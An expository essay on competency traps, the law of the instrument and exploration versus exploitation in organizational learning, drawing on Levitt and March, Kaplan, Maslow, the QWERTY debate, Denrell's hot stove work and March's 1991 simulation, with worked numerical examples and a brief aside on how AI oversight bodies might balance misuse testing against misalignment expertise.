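# Competency traps and the law of the instrument in organizational learning

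## What the two ideas say and where they came from

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using an inferior way of working because it has become good at it. The term comes from the study of organizational learning, which examines how firms, agencies and other bodies change what they do in response to experience. The law of the instrument is an older and looser idea from the philosophy of science that people tend to define their problems to suit the tools they already have. The two are easy to confuse because both end with somebody using the wrong tool.

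An ordinary office can fall into a competency trap. Suppose its staff have done the monthly accounts in the same spreadsheet program for ten years. They know the shortcuts, have built templates, and can close the month in two days. A newer accounting program would let them do it in one day after about six months of use, but their first attempt takes four days and contains mistakes. They go back to the spreadsheet, close the next month in slightly under two days, and are a little less likely to try the new program again. Their decision is reasonable, because the spreadsheet is quicker in any given month and will stay quicker as long as nobody practises with the new program.

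Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, also use software to illustrate the point. They define a competency trap as a situation in which "favorable performance with an inferior procedure" leads an organization to gain more and more practice with that procedure, while its experience with a superior one stays "inadequate to make it rewarding to use". An organization that is plainly failing is therefore not in a competency trap, and neither is one that has no superior procedure to use. Getting steadily better at one thing is usually a good idea, and Levitt and March regard specialization as an advantage if the practice goes to the procedure with the highest potential.

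### Routines and targets

The basic unit in this theory is the routine, a repeatable way of doing something that outlasts the people who carry it out. Levitt and March count rules, procedures, strategies and technologies as routines, along with the beliefs and frameworks that surround them. A shared way of looking at a problem is therefore a routine, and an organization can get better at it, and get stuck in it, much as it can with a machine. Routines also preserve what an organization learned from an experience without preserving the experience itself. A trainee who joins the office in its eleventh year learns the spreadsheet templates and may never hear why anyone chose a spreadsheet.

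Organizations judge their routines against an aspiration level, the result they count as success. Levitt and March observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. If the office aims to close its accounts within three days and does so in two, it has no pressing reason to find out whether one day is possible. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gives the usual assumption that an organization searches less for alternatives when the best one it knows is above the target, and more when it is below. The target also changes, and researchers commonly treat it as some kind of moving average of past results, so an office that has always taken two days comes to expect two days.

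March's paper is also the standard source for the terms exploitation, which means using and refining what an organization already knows, and exploration, which means searching for and trying out what it does not yet know. Every organization needs some of each, but they compete for the same money and staff time. Exploration is at a disadvantage because its returns are less certain, arrive later, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that did the work. An organization that only exploits is likely to settle into a stable but second-rate state, and the competency trap is one way this happens. An organization that only explores has, in March's words, "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". If it keeps dropping each new idea before it has practised it enough to work, it is in a failure trap.

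### The learning curve

All of this depends on skill growing with use, and the evidence for that is good. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s, and again of production during the Second World War, found that the labor cost of an airframe fell as the total number built went up. Levitt and March give the relation as:

Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ

Here C₁ is the direct labor cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant that sets how fast the cost falls. If the first unit of a product takes 1,000 hours of labor and a is 0.322, each doubling of the total number built cuts the hours per unit by a fifth. The second unit takes 800 hours, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The hundredth takes about 227, and the factory has to build another hundred to cut the hours by another fifth.

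Now suppose an engineer proposes a better method, whose first unit would take 600 hours and whose hours per unit fall at the same rate. At any equal level of experience, it takes 40 percent fewer hours. But the factory has already built a hundred units the old way, so its next unit would take about 227 hours by the old method and 600 by the new one. It would have to build about twenty units by the new method before it matched its current time. March states the general point that performance depends jointly on the potential of an activity and on the organization's present competence at it. A manager who looks only at performance cannot tell which of the two is responsible.

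The equation has held up reasonably well across many products, firms and countries, though the rate of learning varies widely between them. Most of the studies that Levitt and March review found that cumulative output mattered more than the current scale of production, changes in the technology, the experience of individual workers or the passage of time. The finding about individual workers suggests that much of the skill belongs to the organization and would survive a change of staff.

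The learning curve cannot show that an organization is learning the right thing, because costs can fall smoothly for decades under a method that nobody should be using. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, point out that falling costs do not reveal the process behind the improvement or demonstrate that experience leads to the best practice.

### The boy with the hammer

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan named the law of the instrument in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioral sciences. Kaplan wrote that a small boy given a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". He applied this to scientists, and thought it no surprise that a scientist formulates problems so that solving them takes "just those techniques in which he himself is especially skilled".

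The book's illustration is less famous than the hammer but more useful. In the longer passage that Marshall reproduces in *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011), several psychologists must select candidates for pilot training. One conducts depth interviews, another uses projective tests, and a third applies statistics to questionnaires. A fourth dismisses the task as a practical matter, beyond a science that cannot yet fully predict what a rat will do in a maze. A fifth, working apart from the others, is building a mathematical model of human learning. Each restates the problem they were all given, and they end up working on different problems.

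Kaplan had been using the line for at least two years by then. The earliest close match in Quote Investigator's *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying, is a report of a banquet speech Kaplan gave to educational researchers in February 1962. The nail came a little later, in 1963, when the psychologist Silvan Tomkins wrote that someone with a hammer tends to look for nails. His essay was about people who had computers and were therefore inclined to study memory and problem solving rather than love and hate. The psychologist Abraham Maslow came close to the modern wording in *The Psychology of Science* (1966). He recalled an automatic car wash that did a beautiful job on cars but treated everything else that entered as a car. He added that if the only tool you have is a hammer, it is tempting "to treat everything as if it were a nail".

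Maslow had been making the argument for twenty years before he used the hammer image. *Problem-Centering vs. Means-Centering in Science* (Maslow, 1946) lists the mistakes that come from caring too much about method. The fourth is "fitting problems to techniques rather than vice-versa." The eighth is the growth of a scientific orthodoxy, which tends to block new methods and to rule many problems out of science altogether. These two effects correspond fairly well to the competency trap and the law of the instrument.

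An even older boy with a hammer appeared in 1868, when the London periodical *Once a Week* warned that a boy given a hammer and chisel would start hacking at the doorposts until somebody taught him better, although the complaint was more about excess energy than faulty perception. No evidence supports the popular attribution of the saying to Mark Twain, and the earliest example of that attribution found by Quote Investigator dates from 1984. By 1967, Lee Loevinger, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, had a version for public bodies: "if there is a government agency, this proves something needs regulating".

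Kaplan and Maslow were describing what they saw among colleagues, not reporting experiments, and Kaplan did not think the tendency was wholly bad. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, Kaplan argued that someone with an idea should push it as far as possible and leave it to others to restrain it. The harm comes when enthusiasts for one technique deny that the others are science. Kenneth Mark Colby, a psychiatrist who simulated neurosis on a computer, made a similar defence in 1963. Colby conceded that the computer program might be the current hammer, "but it must be tried", since nobody could tell by reasoning alone whether it would be of any value.

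Kaplan's passage also makes a point closer to the competency trap. He wrote that training always brings a certain "trained incapacity", meaning that people who have mastered one way of doing a thing find it harder to learn another. Wais establishes in *Trained Incapacity* that the economist Thorstein Veblen coined the phrase in 1914, fifty years before Kaplan used it. Veblen applied it to business people so practised in thinking about money that they could not take in the wider needs of industry. The critic Kenneth Burke later extended it to everyone, and defined it as a state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example was chickens that had learned to come for food at the sound of a bell, and still came when the bell meant punishment.

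### Telling them apart

The law of the instrument concerns how people see a problem. The competency trap concerns which method pays, given the skill they have now.

A competency trap can exist even when everyone knows there is a better option. The accounts staff may agree that the new program is better and still be right to use the spreadsheet for the accounts due on Friday. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as one example. If another layout is faster, a typist may know that and still use the standard one because a letter is due by noon.

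The misperception does not require accumulated skill. Kaplan's boy has only just been given the hammer and presumably has little skill with it, and Maslow's car wash does not improve with practice. In experiments on the Einstellung effect, psychologists have found that a familiar solution can keep people from noticing a better one, even one they could use without retraining.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the accounts staff are in a competency trap, telling them about the new program achieves nothing, because they already know about it. Paying them for the slow months while they learn it might work. If the problem is the law of the instrument, a training budget will go unspent, because nobody thinks training is needed. An outsider who describes the problem in different terms is likely to do more good.

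An organization can also see a problem, be capable of learning to deal with it, and leave it alone because its owners or political masters want something else. From outside, this can look like either of the other two possibilities. Veblen suspected that trained incapacity was perhaps not the main reason business people neglected the needs of industry. They may have disregarded anything except money, out of habit and with a clear conscience.

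The trap and the misperception reinforce each other. Suppose the owner of the office asks why customers are paying late, and the staff produce an excellent spreadsheet of late payers, sorted by region. Perhaps they should have telephoned ten customers and asked, but the office has not telephoned a customer in years, and Levitt and March note that an organization more easily recalls routines it has used recently and often. The staff's skill with spreadsheets has therefore shaped how they see the question. Each question they turn into a spreadsheet then adds to that skill but gives them no practice in talking to customers.

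The aspiration level offers little protection because it can only reveal failures that somebody is measuring. Levinthal and March write of organizations that divide up the world to suit their own departments, where "Problems that are not seen do not exist". They immediately qualify this by saying that the consequences are at least delayed, and that by the time they appear the problem may have become severe or stopped mattering. Until then the organization meets its targets and has no reason to search. The people who built the successful routine also tend to rise to positions of power and stay there after the success has ended.

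Both ideas apply to public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence. These bodies have to deal with two sources of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a criminal who has it write malicious software. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The question is whether skill in testing AI systems for misuse and security flaws keeps these bodies from building the different expertise needed to deal with misalignment.

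## How success with an inferior routine crowds out a better one

Whether skill at one kind of work keeps an organization from learning another depends on how good the other work could become, how bad the organization is at it now, how fast it would improve, and how long the organization will wait. A small example with invented numbers shows how these interact.

In this example, a routine's performance is its potential (the best result it can give) multiplied by the organization's competence at it, which runs from 0 to 1. Each use of a routine closes a fifth of the gap between that competence and 1. The old routine has a potential of 60 and the organization's competence at it is 0.9, so it yields 54. The new routine has a potential of 100, but competence at it is only 0.3, so its first use yields 30. That use raises competence by a fifth of 0.7, to 0.44, so the second use yields 44. The table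 compares an organization that uses only the old routine from now on with one that uses only the new one.

| Use | Old routine | New routine | Running total, new minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 30.0 | −24.0 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 44.0 | −35.2 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 55.2 | −36.2 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 64.2 | −28.9 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 71.3 | −15.1 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 77.1 | +3.9 |

The new routine yields less than the old one for the first three uses and more from the fourth, and by the sixth it has made up the earlier shortfall. Its advantage then keeps growing towards 40 points per use. An organization that judges by the latest result tries the new routine once, gets 30 where it usually gets 54, and goes back to the old one. The old routine then yields 55.2, and 56.2 the time after, so trying the new one again looks slightly less attractive each time.

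Four trials, even years apart, would be enough to convince the organization that the new routine is better, if it kept what it learned from each. The fourth would yield 64.2, and the old routine can never yield more than 60. But staff leave and people forget, and then every trial starts again at 30.

### When the trap fails to form

Different numbers can make the trap disappear or make it much worse.

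| Change to the example | New routine takes the lead | Early losses repaid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4th use | 6th use |
| New potential is 200 | 1st use | No losses |
| New potential is 65 | 11th use | 40th use |
| Each use of the new routine closes half the gap | 2nd use | 3rd use |
| Each use of the new routine closes a tenth of the gap | 6th use | 12th use |

Levitt and March observe that an existing routine is unlikely to survive if the alternative has much greater potential. In this example, the new routine wins on its first trial if its potential is above 180, three times that of the old routine, because the organization is three times as competent at the old one. As practice brings competence at the old routine closer to 1, the threshold rises toward 200. A new routine with a potential of 65 takes forty uses to make up for its losses, and an organization might well be right to turn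 it down.

Fast learning can help or hurt. Levitt and March take this point from a 1985 paper by Scott Herriott, Levinthal and March, which dealt with organizations that learn how to use each routine while also learning which one to use. Learning to use the new routine quickly shortens the period of poor results, as the table shows. Learning quickly which routine to use is dangerous, because the organization acts on early results, which here favor the old routine. If it used each routine three times and compared the averages, it would find 43.1 for the new one and 55.1 for the old, and go back to the old one. After six uses each, the averages would be 57.0 and 56.3, and it would switch to the new one.

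### Why organizations look so close to home

The example assumes an organization that judges by its latest result. Levinthal and March (1993) explain why competent organizations often behave roughly like this. They begin by noting that it is hard to learn anything from experience, because many people in an organization change what they do at the same time and results are noisy, so nobody can easily tell which change caused what.

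Organizations respond by simplifying. They divide themselves into departments and attend to one goal at a time. The marketing department can then try a new campaign and see its effect on marketing, but it ignores the effect on production. According to Levinthal and March, closely linked departments notice errors quickly but struggle to find the cause. Separating them makes causes easier to trace, but a department may then never hear about an error elsewhere.

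Simplification leads to specialization, because successful adaptation in one place removes the pressure to adapt in another. For example, when two drivers are on a collision course and one reacts first, the other doesn't have to. If the same driver always reacts first, only that driver gets practice at avoiding collisions.

Learning at one level of an organization can also crowd out learning at another. An army learns both which weapons to use and how to use the ones it has, and getting better at the second reduces the need for the first. Levinthal and March describe a defense manufacturer whose home market shrinks. Its operating managers sensibly find foreign armies to buy the same products, but this hides from senior managers the question of whether the firm should make something else. In the two-routine example, the rise from 54 to 55.2 is real progress that someone can report, and it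 removes a reason to ask about a routine with a potential of 100.

### Distant times, distant places and failures

Levinthal and March argue that these habits produce three kinds of myopia: organizations overlook the distant future, effects on others, and failures.

Their example of neglecting the distant future is Ford's Model T. Ford became extremely good at making the car cheaply, then had to shut its factory for a considerable time to change over to the Model A. Power can do the same damage as skill. A firm strong enough to set its industry's standards gets little practice at responding to its surroundings because it is used to changing them, and it discovers this weakness when it faces something it cannot control.

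In *Why Successful Companies Fail*, Kim simulates established firms that thrive until the market for their product is nearly saturated. After a disruptive innovation, they lose market share quickly unless they have already invested in new products. Earlier spending on research lowers the risk of collapse. Because Kim wrote the reinforcing loops into the model, it cannot show that real firms work this way, but it illustrates how little warning a firm might get from its own results.

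An organization that overlooks distant places ignores the larger system it belongs to. When one organization explores, others can copy whatever works, while the explorer alone bears the losses from what fails. Each is therefore often better off waiting to copy, but if they all wait, there is nothing to copy. Levinthal and March add that a trap that ruins a firm may not harm the economy, because new firms with new skills take its place. That argument hardly applies where only one organization does the job, as with many public regulators.

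As people learn, they settle into the tasks they do well and see fewer failures. They may then carry their confidence into tasks where they have no such record. Some of the success that gets people promoted was luck, so senior managers tend to be too optimistic about the future.

The problem is worst with rare events. Levinthal and March suggest that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because almost none of them ever experience a disaster. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over a thirty-year career, about 97 percent of engineers at such plants would see no accident. If the plants were ten times as dangerous, about 74 percent would still see none. An uneventful career is therefore weak evidence that a plant is safe, though it must feel like strong evidence to the engineer. Experience makes scientists underconfident about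 major discoveries in the same way, since most of them never make one.

According to *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Erev and Barron proposed in 2005 that individuals rely on small samples of their past experience and so give rare events too little weight, because most small samples contain none. An organization with good records can in principle look at a larger sample, including other people's accidents, but it still has to decide that those accidents are relevant.

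### The success trap and the failure trap

Levinthal and March call the competency trap the success trap when they contrast it with its opposite. Their paper has a misprint where it defines the two activities that an organization has to balance. Both are printed as "exploration", but the second, "the use and development of things already known", should be "exploitation".

In the success trap, exploitation drives out exploration, whose returns come later and are less certain. Managers who often change jobs have little reason to care about returns that arrive after they leave.

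According to Levinthal and March, a rapid rise in aspirations or false feedback about the value of exploration can break the trap. If the organization in the example suddenly decided that anything below 70 was a failure, practice with the old routine would never satisfy it, and it would have to search for another. A manager who wrongly believed that the first trial of a new routine had gone well would try again, and after a few more trials the results would be as good as the manager had believed. Overconfidence can work the same way, since people who underestimate the risks of new ventures start more of them, although most of those ventures fail.

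In the failure trap, exploration drives out exploitation as the organization drops one new idea after another. Levinthal and March give three reasons for this: most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them, and aspirations fall more slowly than they rise. An exceptionally good idea can break the cycle by succeeding at once. So can a fairly rapid fall in aspirations, which might happen if every organization in the field has been failing.

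A target of 70 gets the organization out of the success trap but can put it in the other one. The first four uses of the new routine all fall short of 70, so an organization that applies the target strictly will drop that routine too. It could abandon a dozen routines this way, each with a potential of 100, without practising any of them enough to find out. To escape both traps, it needs to hold the old routine to the target but give the new one time to improve.

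Levinthal and March think the success trap is the more common of the two. They discuss several ways to keep exploration going, including patents, bankruptcy laws that limit losses from failure, and separate units for new ventures. They also suggest teaching newcomers the organization's established beliefs more slowly, an idea March had developed with a simulation. All of these have drawbacks, and Levinthal and March do not claim to know the right balance.

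### The hot stove effect

An organization can also reject a good routine because of bad luck. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They try an option they have overestimated again, and so discover their mistake, but they stay away from one they have underestimated and never find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. They show that it produces a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even among people with no dislike of risk or change.

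*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which learners tend to underestimate an option even though none of them avoids it completely. Each learner takes two samples of an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Those who get a positive average take ten more samples, and those who get a negative average take only one more. A learner who starts with an average of +1 ends, on average, at about +0.17, because the ten later samples dilute the lucky start. A learner who starts at −1 ends at about −0.67. Across all learners the final average is −0.14, and about 59 percent underestimate the option, even though they have all averaged their samples correctly.

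The bias grows when payoffs are more variable and fades as samples accumulate. Denrell also considers learners who follow Bayes' rule, which accounts for how little evidence a small sample provides. If the payoffs and the learners' prior beliefs follow normal distributions, the learners' beliefs are right on average, but most learners still end up too pessimistic. Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals, and cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin that used it to explain how much risk executives take.

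The hot stove effect differs from the competency trap because a stove does not get better with practice. Touching a cold stove once would correct the cat's mistake. In the example, an organization that tests the new routine gets 30, which accurately measures how well the routine works for it today. More tests would only reinforce the mistake of rejecting the routine, unless they also gave the organization practice.

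Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, combine the two ideas. They compare options that start well and decline with options that start badly and improve, where both have the same expected value. Even a rational, forward-looking learner that balances exploration and exploitation optimally comes to prefer the options that start well. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that the bias comes from the uneven correction of errors, so even a well-designed system for choosing among options will disfavor those that improve late. This challenges Levinthal and March, who attributed the trap to myopia.

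Denrell concludes more bluntly in Warwick Business School's *The fading Kodak logo*, an account of this work for managers, that firms should accept the competency trap, calling it "one trap no firm should try to avoid". A firm that sees one option doing well and another doing badly cannot know that the bad one will improve, and most bad options stay bad. Historians notice the exceptions because they already know the outcome.

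The Kodak story fits this argument rather badly. Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975. After Sony produced an electronic camera in 1981, Kodak studied the market and concluded that it had ten years before digital cameras replaced film, a forecast Denrell says was fairly accurate. So Kodak had quite good evidence that digital cameras would improve, and less than the usual uncertainty that makes it rational to keep an existing technology. Denrell is more convincing when he asks about the firms that invested heavily in digital cameras too early and went out of business, since nobody writes case studies about them.

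How far Denrell's advice holds depends on how common late bloomers are and how long the organization expects to last. Suppose some routines that start at 30 are late bloomers like the one in the example, and the rest are duds that yield 30 forever. The organization can tell which it has on the second use, when a late bloomer yields 44. With twenty uses ahead, a late bloomer gains the organization about 484 points in total, while trying a dud twice loses it about 60. The trials are worth making if more than about 11 percent of such routines are late bloomers. With only eight uses ahead, the gain is about 54 and the loss about 57, so just over half the routines would have to be late bloomers. Real results are noisier, and it would usually take more than two trials to tell a late bloomer from a dud.

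Hotaling, Navarro and Newell (2018), in *Skilled Bandits*, tested how people handle such choices. In their first experiment, 201 online participants played five games of fifty choices each. They chose among four "skills", each of which yielded more points the more often they chose it, though some improved faster and further than others. Most people quickly found the best skill, and they needed less exploration in later games. The researchers had warned half of them that a quickly learned skill may be less rewarding in the end. The warning made almost no difference to their scores. Those warned scored about 2,055 points a game, and the others scored 2,052.

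Two further experiments, with 198 and 300 participants, added a lure, a skill that looked almost the same as the best one for the first ten choices and then stopped improving. People learned to avoid the two bad skills but often preferred the lure to the best one. Hotaling and colleagues suggest that people may have explored too little late in the game, or noticed the difference only after a "point of no return", when too few choices remained for a fresh start to be worthwhile.

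These results suggest that people don't always fall into a competency trap when they could. Participants avoided it when early results gave some sign of what was coming, and did worse when early results gave none. However, they played the same game five times, and few organizations can repeat a decision that way. The stakes were also small, and no colleagues' jobs depended on the lure.

### Learning before the need arises

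An organization can avoid some of these problems by learning a new routine before needing it. Levinthal and March describe this as keeping an inventory of knowledge, in the form of contingency plans, experts, outside contacts and skills that nobody is using yet. Inventories matter most when a problem leaves little time to respond, because some abilities take years to build and money does not speed up the process much. In the two-routine example, the organization would give up about 36 points by practicing the new routine three times in a quiet period, and the routine would then yield 64 the next time it was needed.

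"By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it," Levinthal and March write, but before then it is hard to tell which knowledge will matter. An organization can prepare when there are only a few possible emergencies and the right response to each stays the same. When there are many and they keep changing, it has to pay for skills it may never use. Knowledge with an immediate use is much easier to justify because it is easy to specify and the returns come early. An organization that requires every skill to show a return within the year will therefore probably keep investing in the skills it already has.

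What an organization already knows can also help it recognize, take in and use related knowledge from outside, an ability Wesley Cohen and Levinthal called absorptive capacity in 1990. Levinthal and March report Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm's research both produces new knowledge and makes the firm better at absorbing what others have found. A firm with some competence in an emerging technology can also better judge whether that technology is important.

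Absorptive capacity counteracts the competency trap. If experience with the old routine raised starting competence at the new one from 0.3 to 0.55, the first trial would yield 55 against the old routine's 54, and there would be no trap. Practice with an old routine can therefore help or hinder the move to a new one, depending on how much of the skill carries over. A government institute that is good at testing AI systems for misuse will have a head start on testing for misalignment to the extent that the two jobs share methods and staff, but it will start with little competence in the parts they do not share.

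This protection is limited. Levinthal and March, citing other work by Cohen and Levinthal, write that firms learn about opportunities in proportion to their involvement with them. A firm therefore learns most about developments close to what it already does. Volberda and colleagues, in a 2010 paper quoted in the blog post *Competence Traps*, add that firms concentrating on transforming and exploiting the knowledge they absorb may profit in the short term but still fall into the trap.

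### Was the QWERTY keyboard ever inferior?

In the two-routine example, the potential of each routine is given. In practice, it can be very hard to establish which of two routines is better. Levitt and March use the typewriter keyboard as an example of a competency trap, but there has been a long dispute over which keyboard layout is better.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the history of the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent the next six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys by trial and error so that the metal arms that struck the paper would jam less often. Mechanics at Remington, the firearms maker, mostly finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines had no such metal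 arms to jam, and some used a layout called the Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed around Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they were most likely to use at work. Each person who chose QWERTY made it a slightly better choice for the next. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. An employer who paid to retrain a typist also risked losing the typist to another firm. David concludes that competition led the industry to standardize too early on "the wrong system".

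The claim that it was wrong rests largely on a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that fourteen typists in a 1944 Navy study needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed, and that by the end of training they were 74 percent faster than on QWERTY. If the 52 hours produced no useful typing, working 74 percent faster would make up the loss in about 70 hours, or roughly nine working days.

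Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reject the claim that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They found "virtually no evidence" for it in typing experiments, ergonomics studies and the early competition between keyboards, and they judge QWERTY about as good as any alternative. If they are right, QWERTY is not a competency trap.

The 74 percent figure is weak evidence against them because it compares the same typists before and after many hours of training, which may account for some of the gain. In terms of the two-routine example, it mixes the keyboard's potential with the typists' competence. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give a similar group the same hours of extra training on QWERTY and compare the results.

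Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose Dvorak is only 5 percent faster. A typist would then need 1,040 hours of typing to make up for 52 hours of retraining. That is half a year for someone who types all day and more than four years for someone who types for an hour each working day. A full-time typist early in a career might still switch. Most other people would be right not to switch, even though they would use the slower keyboard for the rest of their lives.

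*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes how people can stay with a technology because nobody gains by switching alone, even though all might be better off if they switched at once. Typists who have to use other people's machines face this problem, but an organization choosing its own internal routine usually doesn't, because it can order everyone to change.

David later defended the broader theory in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. He ends the essay by suggesting that economists resist historical explanations because they have already invested so much in other ways of thinking. Even if he is right about economists, this doesn't help establish which keyboard is faster.

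An organization that keeps an old routine when a promising new one is available is in a competency trap only if the new routine has greater potential and the organization has enough time for the later gains to make up for what it would lose while learning. The organization's own results cannot show whether these conditions hold, because it has never practised the new routine, so the best evidence usually comes from others who have.

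## March's 1991 simulation of an organization and its members

An organization can also get evidence from its own members, as long as some of them still disagree with its established views. In his 1991 paper on exploration and exploitation, March simulated on a computer how that disagreement disappears. The simulated organization teaches its members its beliefs and corrects those beliefs by learning from the best-informed members. If it teaches too quickly, members adopt its mistaken beliefs before it can learn from those who knew better.

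The organization in the simulation settles on second-rate beliefs, which Levitt and March count among its routines, and its ordinary way of learning cannot replace them. This outcome resembles a competency trap, but the simulation is not strictly a model of one, because nobody in it gets better at anything through practice.

March expected something like this because the returns from exploration are uncertain, late and distant, which makes them hard to learn from. A firm that improves an existing product may hear from customers within months, but one that pays for basic research may wait ten years to find out whether the research was worthwhile. An organization that adjusts to feedback will therefore improve faster at exploitation than at exploration.

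### The rules

Reality in the model is a list of 30 dimensions, each set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A dimension could stand for any question with a right answer, such as whether customers care more about price or delivery. Each of the 50 members has a belief about every dimension, set at random to 1, 0 or −1, where 0 means no opinion. The organizational code, which stands for the organization's rules, procedures and received wisdom, is another list of 30 beliefs, all of which start at 0.

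A program for the model repeats three steps in each period:

1. Score the code and every member against reality.
2. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, change that belief to the code's with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.
3. Find the members who score higher than the code, and take their majority view on each dimension. Where the code differs from that view, change the code with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of these members who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it.

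Steps 2 and 3 happen at the same time, and both use the beliefs held at the start of the period. Each run eventually reaches equilibrium, where the code and all the members agree on everything. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and averaged the results.

March describes the score as the proportion of reality that someone has right. Rodan (2005) extended the model in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, with the help of March's original program, and calculates the score by subtracting wrong beliefs from right ones and dividing by the number of dimensions. Complete knowledge scores 1 and guessing scores 0, which fits one of March's graphs, where knowledge no better than chance appears as 0. A code that is right on 27 dimensions and wrong on three scores 0.8.

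Nobody in the model observes reality, and members do not talk to one another. Reality affects learning only through the scores, which determine whose beliefs influence the code.

### One belief through one period

Suppose reality is 1 on some dimension and the code is wrong, at −1. Of the five members who score higher than the code overall, four believe 1 and one believes −1, so k is 4 − 1 = 3. If p₂ is 0.5, the code stays at −1 with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and changes to 1 with probability 87.5 percent.

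Meanwhile, members are still learning the code's wrong belief, −1. Suppose 20 of the 50 members hold 1, 18 hold −1 and 12 have no opinion. Each of the 32 who differ from the code switches to −1 with probability p₁. If p₁ is 0.1, about three switch, and 18 of the 20 correct members stay correct. If p₁ is 0.9, about 29 switch, and only two stay correct.

This usually does little harm, because the code has probably just corrected itself and will teach the right answer from the next period on. The harm comes in the one case in eight where the code has not corrected itself. There is then a 95 percent chance under slow socialization that at least three of the four well-informed dissenters still hold 1, compared with 0.4 percent under fast socialization. If at least three do, and the same five members are still the best informed, the majority among them is still right and the code gets another good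 chance to change. Under fast socialization, the error will probably become permanent, since almost everybody now shares it.

### Why slow learners are useful

March found that slower socialization led to more knowledge at equilibrium, especially when the code learned quickly. Knowledge was highest by far when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, obtains the same pattern with algebra. Jo reduces the model to one true-or-false belief. Suppose the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each period the code learns from that member with probability q, and the member gives in to the code with probability p. If the member gives in before the code has learned, the organization stays wrong for good. The probability that it ends up right is:

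q / (p + q − pq)

If q is 0.5, the organization has a 91 percent chance of ending up right with a slow learner (p = 0.1) and a 53 percent chance with a fast one (p = 0.9). Fast socialization has no compensating benefit at equilibrium. When the code is right, every member eventually adopts it, and faster socialization only makes that happen sooner.

March also divided the members into fast learners, with p₁ at 0.9, and slow learners, with p₁ at 0.1. The mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than a uniform one with the same average rate. Jo's formula for two members who both start out right helps to explain this. With q still at 0.5, if each member gives in with probability 0.5, the organization ends up right 76 percent of the time. With one fast and one slow learner, the figure rises to 91 percent because the slow learner tends to hold out. The slow learner alone would achieve almost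 exactly the same figure.

In March's results after 20 periods, the slow learners had contributed most of the gain from variety, but the fast learners knew more. Fast learners benefit from having slow learners around, but slow learners get no such benefit in return. March points out that nobody therefore has an obvious reason to learn slowly. A new employee who wants to do well will learn the rules as quickly as possible, and a manager is unlikely to praise one who learns them slowly.

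### Why newcomers help

Replacing members is another way to maintain disagreement. In each period of March's simulation, each member had a probability p₃ of leaving and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. Turnover lowered members' average knowledge because they had less time to learn. After 20 periods, it had only reduced the code's knowledge when members learned slowly from it, but a moderate amount had increased the code's knowledge when they learned fast.

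Turnover matters more when reality changes. March gave each dimension a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period (p₄ = 0.02), with p₁ and p₂ both at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first, then fell to chance level. Once the members and the code agree on everything, they can no longer learn from each other, even as reality changes. At this rate of change, a fixed set of beliefs loses half its score about every 17 periods. With turnover of 0.1, or about five of the 50 members per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

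The newcomers achieve this because they hold some correct beliefs that the code lacks, not because they know more than the people they replace. On average, a newcomer is right on ten dimensions, wrong on ten and undecided on the other ten. Suppose the code is right on 24 dimensions and wrong on six. A veteran whose beliefs all match the code knows far more than the newcomer but cannot correct any of its errors, while the newcomer is right, on average, about two of the six.

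Those two beliefs are useless at first, because the code is corrected only by members who score higher than it does, and a newcomer almost never does. A few periods later, the newcomer has absorbed most of what the code has right. If one of the two useful beliefs has survived, the newcomer may now be right on 25 dimensions and can help to correct the code. Most newcomers lose both beliefs before then, so the benefit comes from the occasional recruit who keeps one. March warns that the benefit would be much smaller if the organization hired people whose beliefs already matched the code.

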